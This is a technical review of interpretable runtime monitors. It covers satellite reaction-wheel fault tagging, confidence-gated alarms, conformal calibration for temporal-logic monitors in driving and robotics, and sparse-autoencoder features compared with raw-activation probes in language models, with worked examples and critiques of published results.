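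For the wheel with equal current and speed, a simple encoder could average the two readings, and the decoder could output that average twice. This would reproduce a normal reading of (0.5, 0.5) exactly, with an error of zero. It would turn the high-friction reading of (0.8, 0.2) into (0.5, 0.5), with an error of (0.3² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.09. The autoencoder detects the fault because the relationship between the readings has changed, even though both are within limits.

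Capelli and colleagues used telemetry from an ESA Earth-observation satellite with four reaction wheels, named RW0 to RW3. Each wheel has four channels, and each window covers 16 samples of all 16 channels. They trained the autoencoder on 850,000 normal windows and set aside 210,000 for validation and 120,000 for testing. The network has about two million parameters. Its encoder has two convolutional layers followed by a dense layer that produces 256 latent values, the same number as in the input. The network therefore does not have to discard anything, but it still rebuilt the injected faults poorly in testing.

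The researchers added five types of fault to normal windows and adjusted the strength so that each disturbance had the same energy as the normal signal. For a channel whose values have a root mean square of 1, this gives the following sizes:

| Fault | Change to a channel's 16 samples | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A different random amount added to each sample | Standard deviation of 1 |
| Offset | The same amount added to or subtracted from every sample | 1 |
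| Impulse | A jump in one sample | 4 |
| Step | A shift in the first or last eight samples | 1.41 |
| Spectral change | A rotation of the vector of 16 samples | 60 degrees |

The AUC for fault detection was 1 for every fault type when the faults affected all 16 channels. When they affected only one wheel's four channels, it was 1 for four types and 0.97 for offsets.

Capelli and colleagues call these conditions challenging, but a disturbance as strong as the signal is quite large. The results do not show how the detector would handle the early stages of a fault. A drift lasting months hardly changes the telemetry within 16 samples, so the detector could catch it only after the values or the relationships between channels had become unusual.

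A detector with an AUC of 0.97 can also miss many faults when the alarm threshold is strict. The study allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 normal windows. If the scores of normal and faulty windows followed bell curves of equal width, a detector at that limit would catch only about a third of the single-wheel offsets. Real anomaly scores may follow other distributions, so the detection rate at the chosen threshold would be more informative than the AUC.

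### Naming the fault

After an alarm, the system uses 50 directions and 50 clusters to compute a peephole from the dense layer that produces the latent values. Capelli and colleagues considered only windows that the autoencoder had flagged, so the peephole results exclude any faults the autoencoder missed.

When a fault affected all the channels, the peepholes distinguished most shapes well, except for spectral changes, which were partly confused with noise and steps. When a fault affected only one wheel, the shapes were harder to tell apart. Noise overlapped with spectral changes, and offsets overlapped with steps.

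Some of this confusion may not matter much in practice. If a sensor reading suddenly shifts and stays at its new level, the windows that span the change contain a step, and later windows have the same offset in every sample. With windows that advance by one sample, such a shift would produce 15 windows with a step, followed by windows with an offset. An operator could therefore treat the two tags as one group at first and use the later windows to distinguish them.

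Confusing one wheel with another is more serious, because recovery might involve switching off the wrong one. The bias towards the first wheel, RW0, mainly affected offsets, steps and spectral changes.

Suppose the peephole outputs the tag "RW0" for 90% of the offsets on RW0 and 60% of the offsets on each of the other wheels. If all four wheels are equally likely to fail, an "RW0" tag is right only one time in three, barely better than the one in four from guessing. A tag that names another wheel could be much more reliable if faults on RW0 rarely receive it. An operator would need these error rates to interpret the tags.

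### Where the bias towards RW0 could come from

Capelli and colleagues attribute the bias to the trained autoencoder. That is plausible, because the network may have learned to represent changes in RW0 more clearly than changes in the other wheels. But each step in computing the peephole could also cause the bias.

The projection keeps 50 directions, but up to 256 can affect the layer's output. Information about which wheel has an offset could lie mainly in the directions it discards. Good results for noise and impulses would not rule this out, since those faults may affect different directions.

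The clusters could also mix faulty windows from different wheels. In a related set-up, Manovi fitted the clusters to training data from normal operation, so faulty windows might lie far from all of them and collect in one or two wide clusters. Suppose one cluster contains 400 faulty windows, 106 from RW0 and 98 from each of the other wheels. The tag shares are then 0.265 for RW0 and 0.245 for each of the others. This lead of eight windows makes RW0 the leading tag for every window that belongs entirely to the cluster, although 294 of the 400 examples came from other wheels.

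Such a difference could arise even if the researchers injected the same number of faults into every wheel. If the autoencoder detects faults on RW0 slightly more often, and only detected faults count towards the tag frequencies, RW0 will have more examples. The software could also favour RW0 in ties, because common numerical libraries return the first entry when several are equally large, and RW0 is presumably first in the list. The paper does not mention ties, but this explanation would be easy to check.

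The following tests could separate the possible causes:

| Possible source | Test |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Train a linear classifier to identify the wheel from the dense layer's full input |
| Projection | Train the same classifier on the corevector, then increase the number of directions from 50 towards 256 |
| Clusters | Compare the peephole with the classifier trained on the corevector, and refit the clusters with faulty windows included |
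| Tag frequencies | Use equal numbers of detected faults from each wheel, and change the order of the tags |

If the classifier identifies all four wheels from the full input but fails on the corevector, the projection has removed the information. If it succeeds on both, the problem is in the clusters or tags. If it fails even on the full input, the autoencoder is the most likely cause, although a linear classifier could miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

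Capelli and colleagues avoided adding a neural classifier because it would be opaque and might require too much computation on board. These objections don't apply to a diagnostic test on the ground. If the test suggests that the autoencoder causes the bias, retraining it with the wheels' channels in a different order would show whether the bias depends on the physical wheel or on the position of its channels in the input.

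### Fault labels without peepholes

The autoencoder's errors already give a simple clue to where a fault is. The system adds up the errors of all 16 channels to calculate the anomaly score, but it could also add them up separately for each wheel. If the four totals were 0.02, 0.03, 0.71 and 0.04, an engineer would first suspect the third wheel.

This method can fail because an autoencoder may spread the error across channels. In the two-reading example, the error is 0.3 for both current and speed, whichever reading is wrong. With 16 channels, the faulty wheel might be easier to distinguish. Capelli and colleagues do not compare peepholes with the summed errors for each wheel, so their results do not show that activations are needed to locate a fault.

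Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels*, obtained readable labels from a physical model of the wheels. Their algorithm looks for changes in friction, estimates the model's parameters, and passes them to a classifier that distinguishes normal operation from several friction problems. The algorithm reached about 95% accuracy with a false-positive rate below 3%, and took around a tenth of a second to run. They trained the classifier on simulated data, most of it normal. If the test data had a similar mix, the accuracy figure would be a poor measure of how well the algorithm identifies rare faults, because a classifier that labelled everything "normal" could also score highly.

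A physical model ties each label to a mechanism such as friction, whereas a label such as "step" describes only the shape of a signal. But engineers must build a model for each subsystem.

Methods that explain a fault detector's decision can point to the wrong part, even when researchers know which part is faulty. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin simulated faults in wheels and thrusters and trained a random forest to detect them. They then used two common methods, LIME and SHAP, to estimate how much each input contributed to the detector's decision. In the harder of two simulated rendezvous scenarios, LIME ranked a relevant input first in 27% of cases and SHAP in 32%, even though both methods were applied only to correct detections.

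The researchers also compared the explanations with an ideal answer, using cosine similarity. LIME averaged 0.67 and SHAP 0.71 when the ideal answer included the command sent to the faulty part. The averages fell to 0.48 and 0.54 when it included only the part itself. Results were generally worse for harder cases, which combined weaker faults with later onset or more irrelevant inputs. These experiments did not involve peepholes, but they suggest that tests with large, easily detected faults may overstate how well faults can be located.

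### One real anomaly

The test set also contained a real anomaly that domain experts had identified. The peepholes that Capelli and colleagues computed for this event indicated an offset or step, which matched the telemetry.

Manovi appears to describe the same event in more detail. The signal shifted to a new level and then partly recovered, so neither "offset" nor "step" fully described it. Both tags rose together at the onset. This version used a different autoencoder and a much smaller summary of six directions and five clusters, taken from the network's final dense layer. The two versions agree, which suggests that the result does not depend on one exact configuration.

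Tags learned from artificial faults gave a sensible description of a real one, which is encouraging. But a single event is very little evidence of reliability. Peepholes that were right in only 5% of real anomalies would still get a single case right one time in 20. The many windows recorded during the event do not change this, because they all come from the same fault.

The description was also fairly easy to match, since two of the five tags counted as a match and a tag chosen at random would have matched 40% of the time. The offset was visible in the telemetry and several channels changed together, so the event did not clearly test whether peepholes could locate a faulty wheel. Manovi calls their ability to locate faults weak but useful.

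Manovi also states that separate limits on each channel failed to detect the real anomaly in time, while monitoring the channels jointly revealed it earlier. If so, the autoencoder may have provided most of the practical benefit. The thesis does not report the detection times, so it does not show how much warning the operators could have gained.

### When low confidence suppresses an alarm

An alarm may trigger recovery before a person has checked it, so Manovi proposes adding a score for how much to trust the detector. The proposal builds on Manovi, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*. If A(X) is the anomaly score for a window X and R(X) is the confidence score, the system raises an alarm only when

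A(X) > τ_A and R(X) > τ_R

where τ_A and τ_R are thresholds. There are four possible outcomes:

| Anomaly score | Confidence | Interpretation | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Normal, and the detector is reliable | Continue with routine logging |
| High | High | Faulty, and the detector is reliable | Raise an alarm, start diagnosis and possibly recovery |
| Low | Low | Apparently normal, but the detector is unreliable | Continue, but log more data and issue a mild warning or tighten the fixed limits |
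| High | Low | Apparently faulty, but the detector is unreliable | Log and diagnose, delay drastic action and hand over to the ground |

The third outcome is a useful addition to an ordinary detector. During an unfamiliar manoeuvre, for example, the wheels might be faulty despite a low anomaly score, and the low confidence would warn the operator of this.

The fourth outcome, a high anomaly score with low confidence, is the dangerous one. It may be a false alarm, and the satellite could respond by switching off a healthy wheel, which is a reason to wait. But it may also be a new type of fault, and waiting for help from the ground is of little use if the spacecraft is behind the Sun and out of contact.

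The confidence formulas in the thesis make this problem much worse. The simplest one is

Rₒ(X) = 1 − (share of normal validation windows with a score no higher than A(X))

The confidence is the share of normal windows with a higher anomaly score than the new one. Suppose 210 of 210,000 validation windows exceed the alarm threshold. Any new window that crosses the threshold then has a confidence of at most 210/210,000 = 0.001, so the system can never raise an alarm if τ_R is 0.5.

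Lowering τ_R to 0.0001 does not solve the problem. The system will raise an alarm only if more than 21 of the 210,000 normal windows have a higher anomaly score than the new one. Some mild anomalies will trigger an alarm, but a severe fault whose score exceeds all 210,000 will not, because its confidence is zero.

Manovi also proposes computing confidence from the Mahalanobis distance between the latent values and their average over normal windows. For 16 latent values that follow a bell curve, an ordinary window has a squared distance of about 16 and a confidence of about 0.45. At a squared distance of 40, the confidence falls below 0.001. A fault that moves the latent values far from normal therefore lowers the confidence in its own detection. The version based on peepholes applies the same formula to the corevector, without using the tags, and has the same problem.

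These formulas measure how normal an input looks, not how likely the detector is to be right. A designer could estimate that likelihood by checking how often alarms with similar scores were correct, but this requires labelled faults.

*Hera AI FDIR* (Voldrich, Luschykov and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for Hera's four wheels that has two outputs besides its prediction. One estimates whether the prediction would stay the same if the data varied slightly. The other is a p-value, which measures how unusual an input is compared with normal examples. The p-value is much like Manovi's simplest confidence score, but here a low value counts as evidence of a fault.

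Voldrich and colleagues call one strategy "reckless" because it raises an alarm only if the detector and the p-value both indicate a fault. The "cautious" strategy raises an alarm if either one indicates a fault or if confidence is low. In tests with seven types of artificial anomaly, cautious strategies missed fewer faults but raised more false alarms.

An invented example shows how large the trade-off can be. Suppose a detector flags 95 of 100 faulty windows and 100 of 100,000 normal ones. Confidence is low for 40 of the flagged faults, three of the five missed faults, 80 of the flagged normal windows and 920 of the others. The possible rules give these results:

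| Alarm rule | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| High anomaly score and high confidence | 55 | 20 |
| High anomaly score only | 95 | 100 |
| High anomaly score or low confidence | 98 | 1,020 |

A safer design would raise the alarm based on the anomaly score alone and use confidence only to choose the response. The satellite could switch to its spare wheel if confidence is high, or take an easily reversed step, save the telemetry and alert the ground if it is low. The designer would still need a confidence score that does not automatically fall as the fault gets worse.

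### Tests on space hardware

Several groups have run anomaly detectors on processors intended for spacecraft. Manovi reports that convolutional autoencoders and a simpler linear method met their time and memory limits on the GR740, a radiation-tolerant processor used in many European missions. Voldrich and colleagues ran their detector on a LEON3, also radiation-tolerant, where the network's calculations needed 15.78 kilobytes of working memory, not counting the program itself.

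Koch and colleagues also measured power, using a programmable chip on a test board that drew about 5 watts at its peak. The computations added at most 0.32 watts to the average power. Moving a network to this hardware could reduce its accuracy. Converting one autoencoder to integer arithmetic lowered its accuracy from 82.5% to 58.9%, and retraining it to account for the conversion raised it only to 66.1%. Another network's false-positive rate rose from 7% to 29%, possibly because of memory interference from other hardware. A third network lost no accuracy.

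These changes would also affect peepholes, because integer arithmetic alters the activations. A designer would have to check the clusters and tags on the converted network as well as on the original.

The overhead of the summaries themselves is less certain, because the evidence consists of estimates. Manovi gives formulas for how the computation grows with the size of the confidence scores, but no running times on the GR740. Capelli and colleagues describe the overhead of a peephole as marginal but do not measure it.

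A rough calculation supports them. If most of the autoencoder's two million parameters are in two dense layers of equal size, the layer used for the peephole has about 4,000 inputs. Projecting these onto 50 directions takes about 200,000 multiplications, and the clusters and tags take another 130,000. The two dense layers alone need about two million, so the peephole adds at most about 17% to the autoencoder's computation. It also adds about 1 megabyte of stored numbers to the network's 8. The system computes a peephole only after an alarm, so the average added computation should be much lower, but the on-board schedule must still reserve time for it.

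Teams can install such monitors after launch. Hera's flight software initially lacked full fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) capability because the launch date could not be postponed, according to ESA's *Cruise control*. In October 2025, Voldrich and colleagues planned to run their detector on the spacecraft's second processor core and to make its decisions easier to explain.

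## Driving and robotics studies of monitors with readable conditions

Researchers in driving and robotics have built readable monitors that work differently from peepholes. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss learn rules about external conditions, such as darkness or overcast skies (*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, 2025). Hoxha, Schön and colleagues train a separate network to estimate from images how well a vehicle meets its safety requirements (*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, 2026). Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues also use a separate network, to compare camera images with reference pictures (*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, 2026).

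None of these three monitors inspects the internal processing of the network that controls the vehicle or robot. If that network makes an error on an easy scene, or a particle flips one of its bits, the monitors can detect the problem only after it has a visible effect.

### Rules about when a detector is unreliable

Salvi and colleagues built a driving monitor that predicts whether YOLOv5, an object detector, will miss an object in a camera image. Its inputs are eight attributes of the scene and image: weather, road type, time of day, brightness, clearness, contrast, and two yes-or-no entries for blur and low contrast. To train the monitor, they ran YOLOv5 on 6,127 images from BDD100k, a collection of real driving scenes, and recorded where it missed an object.

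The learning algorithm groups images with similar attributes and represents each group by a typical example, or prototype. An image's membership in a group is

μ = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²)

where d is its distance from the prototype and σ is the spread of the group. Membership is 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.2 at 2σ, which is why the rules count as "fuzzy". Each group has one rule: if the conditions resemble the prototype, a linear formula estimates whether the detector will fail. At run time, the monitor computes the attributes and applies these rules.

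Training produced ten rules, two of which indicated unreliable conditions. The prototype for one was a dark city street on a clear night, and for the other, a city street on an overcast day. A snowy city street in daytime counted as reliable. Because the rules are readable, an engineer can question them, and might well ask why snow counts as reliable when an overcast day does not. But the resulting list of forbidden conditions gives exact values, such as a brightness of 18.167, without specifying how close a scene must be to them to count.

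The researchers compared the monitor with other classifiers on up to 2,626 further images. They counted a miss as hazardous if it could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. The table gives the share of errors caught, calculated from the published scores, and the share of images with an unnecessary warning:

| Monitor | Any missed object: caught | Unnecessary warnings | Hazardous misses: caught | Unnecessary warnings |
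|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 24% | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 21% | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 21% | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 7% | 5% | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 1% | 0% | 3% |

The fuzzy monitor's scores correspond to 84 warnings, 46 of them for images with a missed object. Picking 84 images at random would be expected to find about 35, so the rules contain some information. None of the warnings fell on the 13 hazardous misses. That could easily be chance with so few warnings, but there is no evidence here that the monitor protects against hazardous misses.

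Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor increased safety more than the alternatives while keeping the system available. Their results support only the claim about availability. They attribute the small safety gain to having already excluded the unreliable conditions, but the detector still missed an object in at least 41% of the images. They do not report a warning delay, which cannot be measured from separate still images.

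### Turning a safety requirement into a number

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements that involve time. Take the rule "the gap ahead has stayed above 1 metre for the last four steps". Hoxha and colleagues would write it as

□[0,4] (gap − 1 ≥ 0)

The square means "always", and [0,4] covers the current step and the four before it. If the five gaps are 2.4, 2.0, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.2 metres, the margins are 1.4, 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The rule must hold at every step, so its overall margin, called robustness, is the smallest of these, 0.2. If the next gap is 0.9 metres, the robustness falls to −0.1 and the vehicle has violated the rule. The robustness stays negative until that step leaves the window, even if the gap widens again immediately.

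"Eventually" takes the largest margin instead of the smallest. Joining two rules with "and" takes the smaller robustness, and "or" takes the larger.

A margin is simple to calculate when a system can measure the gap. Hoxha and colleagues estimate margins from four consecutive images of 64 × 64 pixels. Their encoder condenses the images into 128 numbers and passes them to an output layer whose entries are named. The rolling monitor version estimates seven current margins, such as the clearance ahead, and stores them to evaluate rules about the past. The semantic-basis version directly estimates 70 values, one for "always" and one for "eventually" for each of the seven conditions in each of five time windows. An operator can combine either version's outputs into new rules without retraining.

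These outputs are a labelled summary of the monitor's own encoder, not of the network that makes the decision. In a concept bottleneck model, the decision-making network itself has to pass its information through named values.

### Allowing for estimation errors

The estimated margins may be too optimistic, so the monitor subtracts an allowance chosen by conformal calibration. The designer sets aside runs that played no part in training and records how far the monitor overestimated the margin in each. Suppose nine runs give overestimates of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 metres, and the designer accepts an error rate α of 20%. The allowance is the kth smallest of the n values, where

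k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the allowance is 0.5. An estimated margin of 0.7 gives a lower bound of 0.2, so the monitor certifies the condition as safe. An estimate of 0.4 gives a lower bound of −0.1, so the monitor reports "uncertain".

The guarantee assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten runs is equally likely. The new run's error is therefore equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it falls within the allowance at least 80% of the time. The guarantee holds however poor the network is, because a poor network gets a larger allowance.

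Hoxha and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage and tested the monitor on simulated pedestrian crossings and on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They used 50,000 Waymo scenes for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. Their baseline also estimated separate margins but divided the permitted error among all the values in a rule. If a rule covers 17 steps, each value is allowed an error rate of only about 0.6%, so the baseline needs very large margins.

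At the simulated crossing, the gap ahead was safe throughout every 17-step window. The semantic-basis monitor certified 87.4% of these windows as safe, the rolling monitor 60.0% and the baseline 36.2%. The rolling monitor must allow for the worst of 17 separate errors, whereas the semantic-basis monitor estimates the result for the whole window at once.

One safety condition on the Waymo scenes, labelled pₛ, shows the cost of certifying more. Vehicles met it 96% of the time:

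| Monitor | All moments certified safe | Unsafe moments certified safe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.5% | 1.9% |
| Rolling | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| Semantic-basis | 85.0% | 31.9% |

Of 1,000 moments, 40 would be unsafe, and the semantic-basis monitor would certify about 13 of those as safe. A 90% coverage guarantee permits 100 overestimated bounds per 1,000, so it could hold even if the monitor certified all 40 unsafe moments as safe.

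A stricter calibration makes the bounds hold at every moment of a run with 90% probability. It eliminated false certifications in the tests, but the semantic-basis monitor certified only 52.0% of moments for the same condition. For a rule that combined three safety conditions, the monitor certified no moments, although vehicles met the rule 34% of the time. The study does not report detection delay for either calibration.

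### What distribution shift does to the guarantee

Exchangeability fails if, for example, the designer calibrates in clear weather and the vehicle then drives in fog. One measure of the change is the total variation distance ε, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two situations. A guarantee of 80% can then fall to 80% minus ε.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a larger allowance to compensate for the shift. With nine calibration runs and ε = 0.1, the allowance rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the largest error in the list, and the estimated margin of 0.7 is no longer enough for a certificate. Once ε reaches the accepted error rate, here 0.2, no finite allowance is enough, however many runs the designer collects. In an experiment with a target of 80% and an ε of 0.142, only the corrected method reached the target,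 not the ordinary one.

That version bounds only the robustness of the whole rule. Another version, which is more readable, bounds every elementary condition, so it can identify which one is likely to fail. The more readable version met the 80% target even without the correction, because bounding every condition is already more cautious.

The correction requires a limit, ε, on a shift that nobody has observed yet. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) treat ε as an adjustable setting in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, acknowledging that designers often do not know it in advance.

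Designers who have some deployment data can give more weight to calibration runs that resemble it, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*. This effectively shrinks the calibration set. If 10 of 100 runs have a weight of 9 and the others 0.1, the set is equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted runs. In their tests, weighting made little difference once they had adapted the rules to deployment data.

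*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) places no limit on how much the data can shift, but it guarantees only an average error rate over time. The prediction made at the moment of a shift can still be almost certain to miss the true value, and that may be the most important prediction for a car entering a fog bank.

Robot tests show that this is a practical problem. *SAFE* (2025) computes an unlabelled failure score from the internal vector of a robot's control network, or policy, and sets its threshold by conformal calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested this detector on a real arm after changing objects, lighting and instructions. It reported F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. For one policy, the detector scored 0.41, while always predicting failure would have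 scored 0.73. Adding altered scenes and instructions to training and calibration raised the detector's score to 0.54. For another policy, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 that always predicting failure would have scored.

### Defining conditions with pictures

Hoxha and colleagues need true distances to train their encoder. Embedding temporal logic instead lets an engineer define a condition with reference images. A pretrained encoder turns each image into a vector, called an embedding. The condition counts as met if the current image's embedding is close enough to one of the reference embeddings.

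In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, the condition is "object not grasped" and the threshold is 0.409. Four successive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting these from the threshold gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The fourth margin is negative, so the rule "always not grasped" fails at that image, when the gripper has closed on the object.

The logic also has an "until" operator, which can express conditions such as "holding until placed". This condition requires the gripper to hold the object at every step before it reaches its destination. A robot that drops a glass halfway, picks it up and then places it would violate this condition but satisfy "grasp, then place". The experiments tested simpler patterns, such as "grasp, then place".

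In conformal calibration, the designer finds the largest distance in each calibration run among images that truly meet the condition, then sets the threshold to the kth smallest of these distances. With ten runs and an error rate of 10%, k is 9.9 rounded up to 10, so the run with the largest distance alone determines the threshold. The method guarantees a limit on the rate of missed detections, but not of false ones. In a simulated driving task, the monitor recognised 93% of true "goal reached" images with this threshold, up from 83%, but the share of its detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%.

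In three simulated robot-arm tasks, the monitor had an average F1 score of 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the best baseline, which estimates how typical an embedding is. With conformal thresholds, the monitor's score dropped to 0.789, so the advantage disappeared.

Kapoor and colleagues also used DROID, a collection of real robot recordings. On five tasks, the monitor averaged an F1 score of 0.813, against 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024 and a weak baseline by current standards. A further test on 15 recordings was less successful. The monitor detected every true case of the "release" condition, but only 16% of its "release" detections were correct, which means it reported the condition in almost every image. An open gripper looks much the same before grasping an object as after releasing it.

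The monitor still got the order "hold, then release" right in all 15 recordings. But the researchers had selected recordings with that order, so a monitor that always reported it would have done equally well. They give no detection delays and acknowledge that distances between embeddings are not fully interpretable. An engineer can name a condition "holding" without knowing whether the measured distance depends on the grip, the lighting or the background.

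### Named features inside a robot's policy

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) monitor a robot policy using its own activations in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They match features to concepts such as "gripper near bowl" or "gripper closing next", and count a name as reliable only if it is correct at least 90% of the time when the feature is strongly active in new runs.

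An external monitor could detect that a gripper has closed too early, but not why. If "gripper closing next" is active and "gripper near bowl" is not, a monitor that reads the network's labelled activations reports an early decision to close rather than a misjudged bowl position.

Using named features did not reduce detection performance on π0.5, a robot policy tested in simulation. The monitor that used them had an AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that read all the activations. It raised false alarms on 3% of successful runs instead of 6%, and typically detected a failure 10 steps after it began instead of 25. On OpenVLA, another policy, the two monitors performed about equally well.

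Diagnosis was much weaker. The written explanation identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. The researchers blame the limited list of concepts, which did not distinguish some stages of the task.

### Naming a fault or checking a condition

The satellite peephole identifies a fault after an alarm, whereas a condition monitor runs continuously and can report that every condition is met. The monitor can also respond to a fault that nobody listed. For example, if an unknown defect makes a car follow too closely, the monitor can warn about the short gap as long as its own camera works. If the car and the monitor share a camera, fog on it could cause errors in both.

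A violated condition suggests an immediate response, such as braking, but does not identify what to repair. A gap of 0.8 metres might mean that the detector missed a vehicle or that the brakes are worn. A correct fault tag could help an engineer distinguish between these causes.

Continuous checking also creates many opportunities for false alarms, especially with certified bounds. The semantic-basis monitor left 12.6% of the safe moments in the 17-step crossing test uncertified, so a vehicle that braked at every uncertified moment would often brake unnecessarily.

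A rule about the past can detect a violation only after it has begun. Zhao and colleagues instead forecast the next steps and bound the forecast error. None of the three condition monitors has a measured warning time, whereas the TRIM study tested how well its monitor predicted later errors.

### From simulations and recordings to deployment

For the Waymo experiment, Hoxha and colleagues redrew each scene of real traffic as a small overhead picture instead of using camera images. They chose the calibration and test scenes at random from the same pool, which makes the method's assumption of exchangeability plausible. The observed coverage therefore supports the method under that assumption, but does not show that the coverage would hold in another city or in snow.

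A recorded scene also does not change in response to a monitor's warning, so it cannot show whether braking would have prevented a collision or caused one from behind. A simulator can test this, but only with the vehicle behaviour and sensor faults that its designers included.

Hazards are also rare in ordinary recordings. The real photographs in BDD100k yielded only 13 hazardous misses. Even a monitor that caught all 13 could have a true miss rate as high as about 20% (at 95% confidence).

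Ahmed and colleagues' monitor using named features had an AUC of 0.991 with π0.5 in simulation, but 0.70 and 0.60 in two tasks on a real robot arm. The monitor that read all the activations fell to 0.74 and 0.61, and the uncertainty ranges for both monitors included chance. The researchers attribute this to the operator, who stopped failing attempts after about two seconds and left little of each failure to detect. A version of the monitor they had chosen in advance did better, catching 8 of 11 failures in one task with one false alarm, typically two seconds before the operator intervened.

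## Labelled features and raw-activation probes in language models

The named features in Ahmed and colleagues' robot monitor came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool researchers first used to interpret language models. The most detailed comparisons between named features and raw activations also come from language models. In most of these comparisons, a simple probe on the raw activations detects its target at least as well as a probe on named features. But named features have been more useful for finding faults in training data, and named outputs let people write explicit rules for when to raise an alarm.

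### How a linear probe scores a text

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer produces an activation vector for every token. A linear probe is a linear classifier that reads these activations. One common version averages its weighted sum over all n tokens:

p = σ((1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ + b)

Here xⱼ is the activation vector for token j, w holds the weights, and b is a constant. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score s into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and a text has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (3, 1). The products w·xⱼ are 2 and 5, which average 3.5. Adding b gives a score of 2.5, so p = σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92.

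The designer fits w and b to labelled examples without changing the language model. Another version reads only the last token, whose activations can reflect all the text before it. Either way, the operator sees one number for one property, such as "harmful request". Several probes with different names would form a labelled summary.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into its list of features, a, and then rebuilds x from that list:

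z = ReLU(E(x − c) + e)

a = z, with all but its K largest entries set to zero

x̂ = Da + c

Training adjusts the tables E and D and the constants c and e so that x̂ stays close to x. Each column of D is one feature's direction in activation space. The features are initially unnamed, and to name one, researchers usually give a language model some passages in which the feature is strongly active and ask for a short description.

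A sparse autoencoder lengthens the activation vector, whereas a peephole shortens it. The autoencoder in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) turned 4,096 activations into 32,768 features. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active for each token.

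The designer therefore has to select features to get a short summary. A common method is to compare each feature's average in positive and negative examples and keep the features with the largest differences. A feature that averages 0.9 on harmful requests and 0.1 on harmless ones would rank above one that averages 0.5 and 0.4. As with a peephole, selecting features can discard information about the target but cannot add any.

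The features may also not match the concepts that a network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. They compared feature-based probes, which used 16 or 128 selected features, with five standard methods that read the raw activations, including logistic regression (a linear probe) and a small neural network.

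For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then checked whether adding feature-based probes to the candidates improved the result. With plenty of training data, a feature-based probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average AUC fell slightly. An extra candidate can lower the test score if it does best on validation data by chance. Feature-based probes did not help on average with scarce or unbalanced training data either, and they had no advantage when some labels were wrong.

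They also tended to do worse under distribution shift. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, because the feature was not active on the French phrase. The description was correct for the examples it was based on, but an operator who relied on it would have expected the feature to work in French too.

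How well feature-based probes compare with raw-activation probes can depend on which raw probes are included. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, feature-based probes outperformed raw probes on 2.2% of the datasets when both read only the last token. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the raw probes still read only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers added attention probes, which read the raw activations of all tokens and learn how much weight to give each one.

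### Finding faults in the training data

Named features did reveal problems in the datasets. In one dataset, a single feature separated human writing from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and the researchers found that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. A probe trained on this dataset could score well by learning that difference in punctuation.

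Another feature revealed errors in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The feature was active on many ungrammatical sentences labelled as grammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature was more accurate than probes trained on the original labels. This makes sense because the autoencoder had learned the feature without those labels.

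Kantamneni and colleagues could find both problems without a sparse autoencoder, for example by running an ordinary probe on a large collection of text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. But ready-made descriptions save work, and a list of features can separate cues that a single probe mixes.

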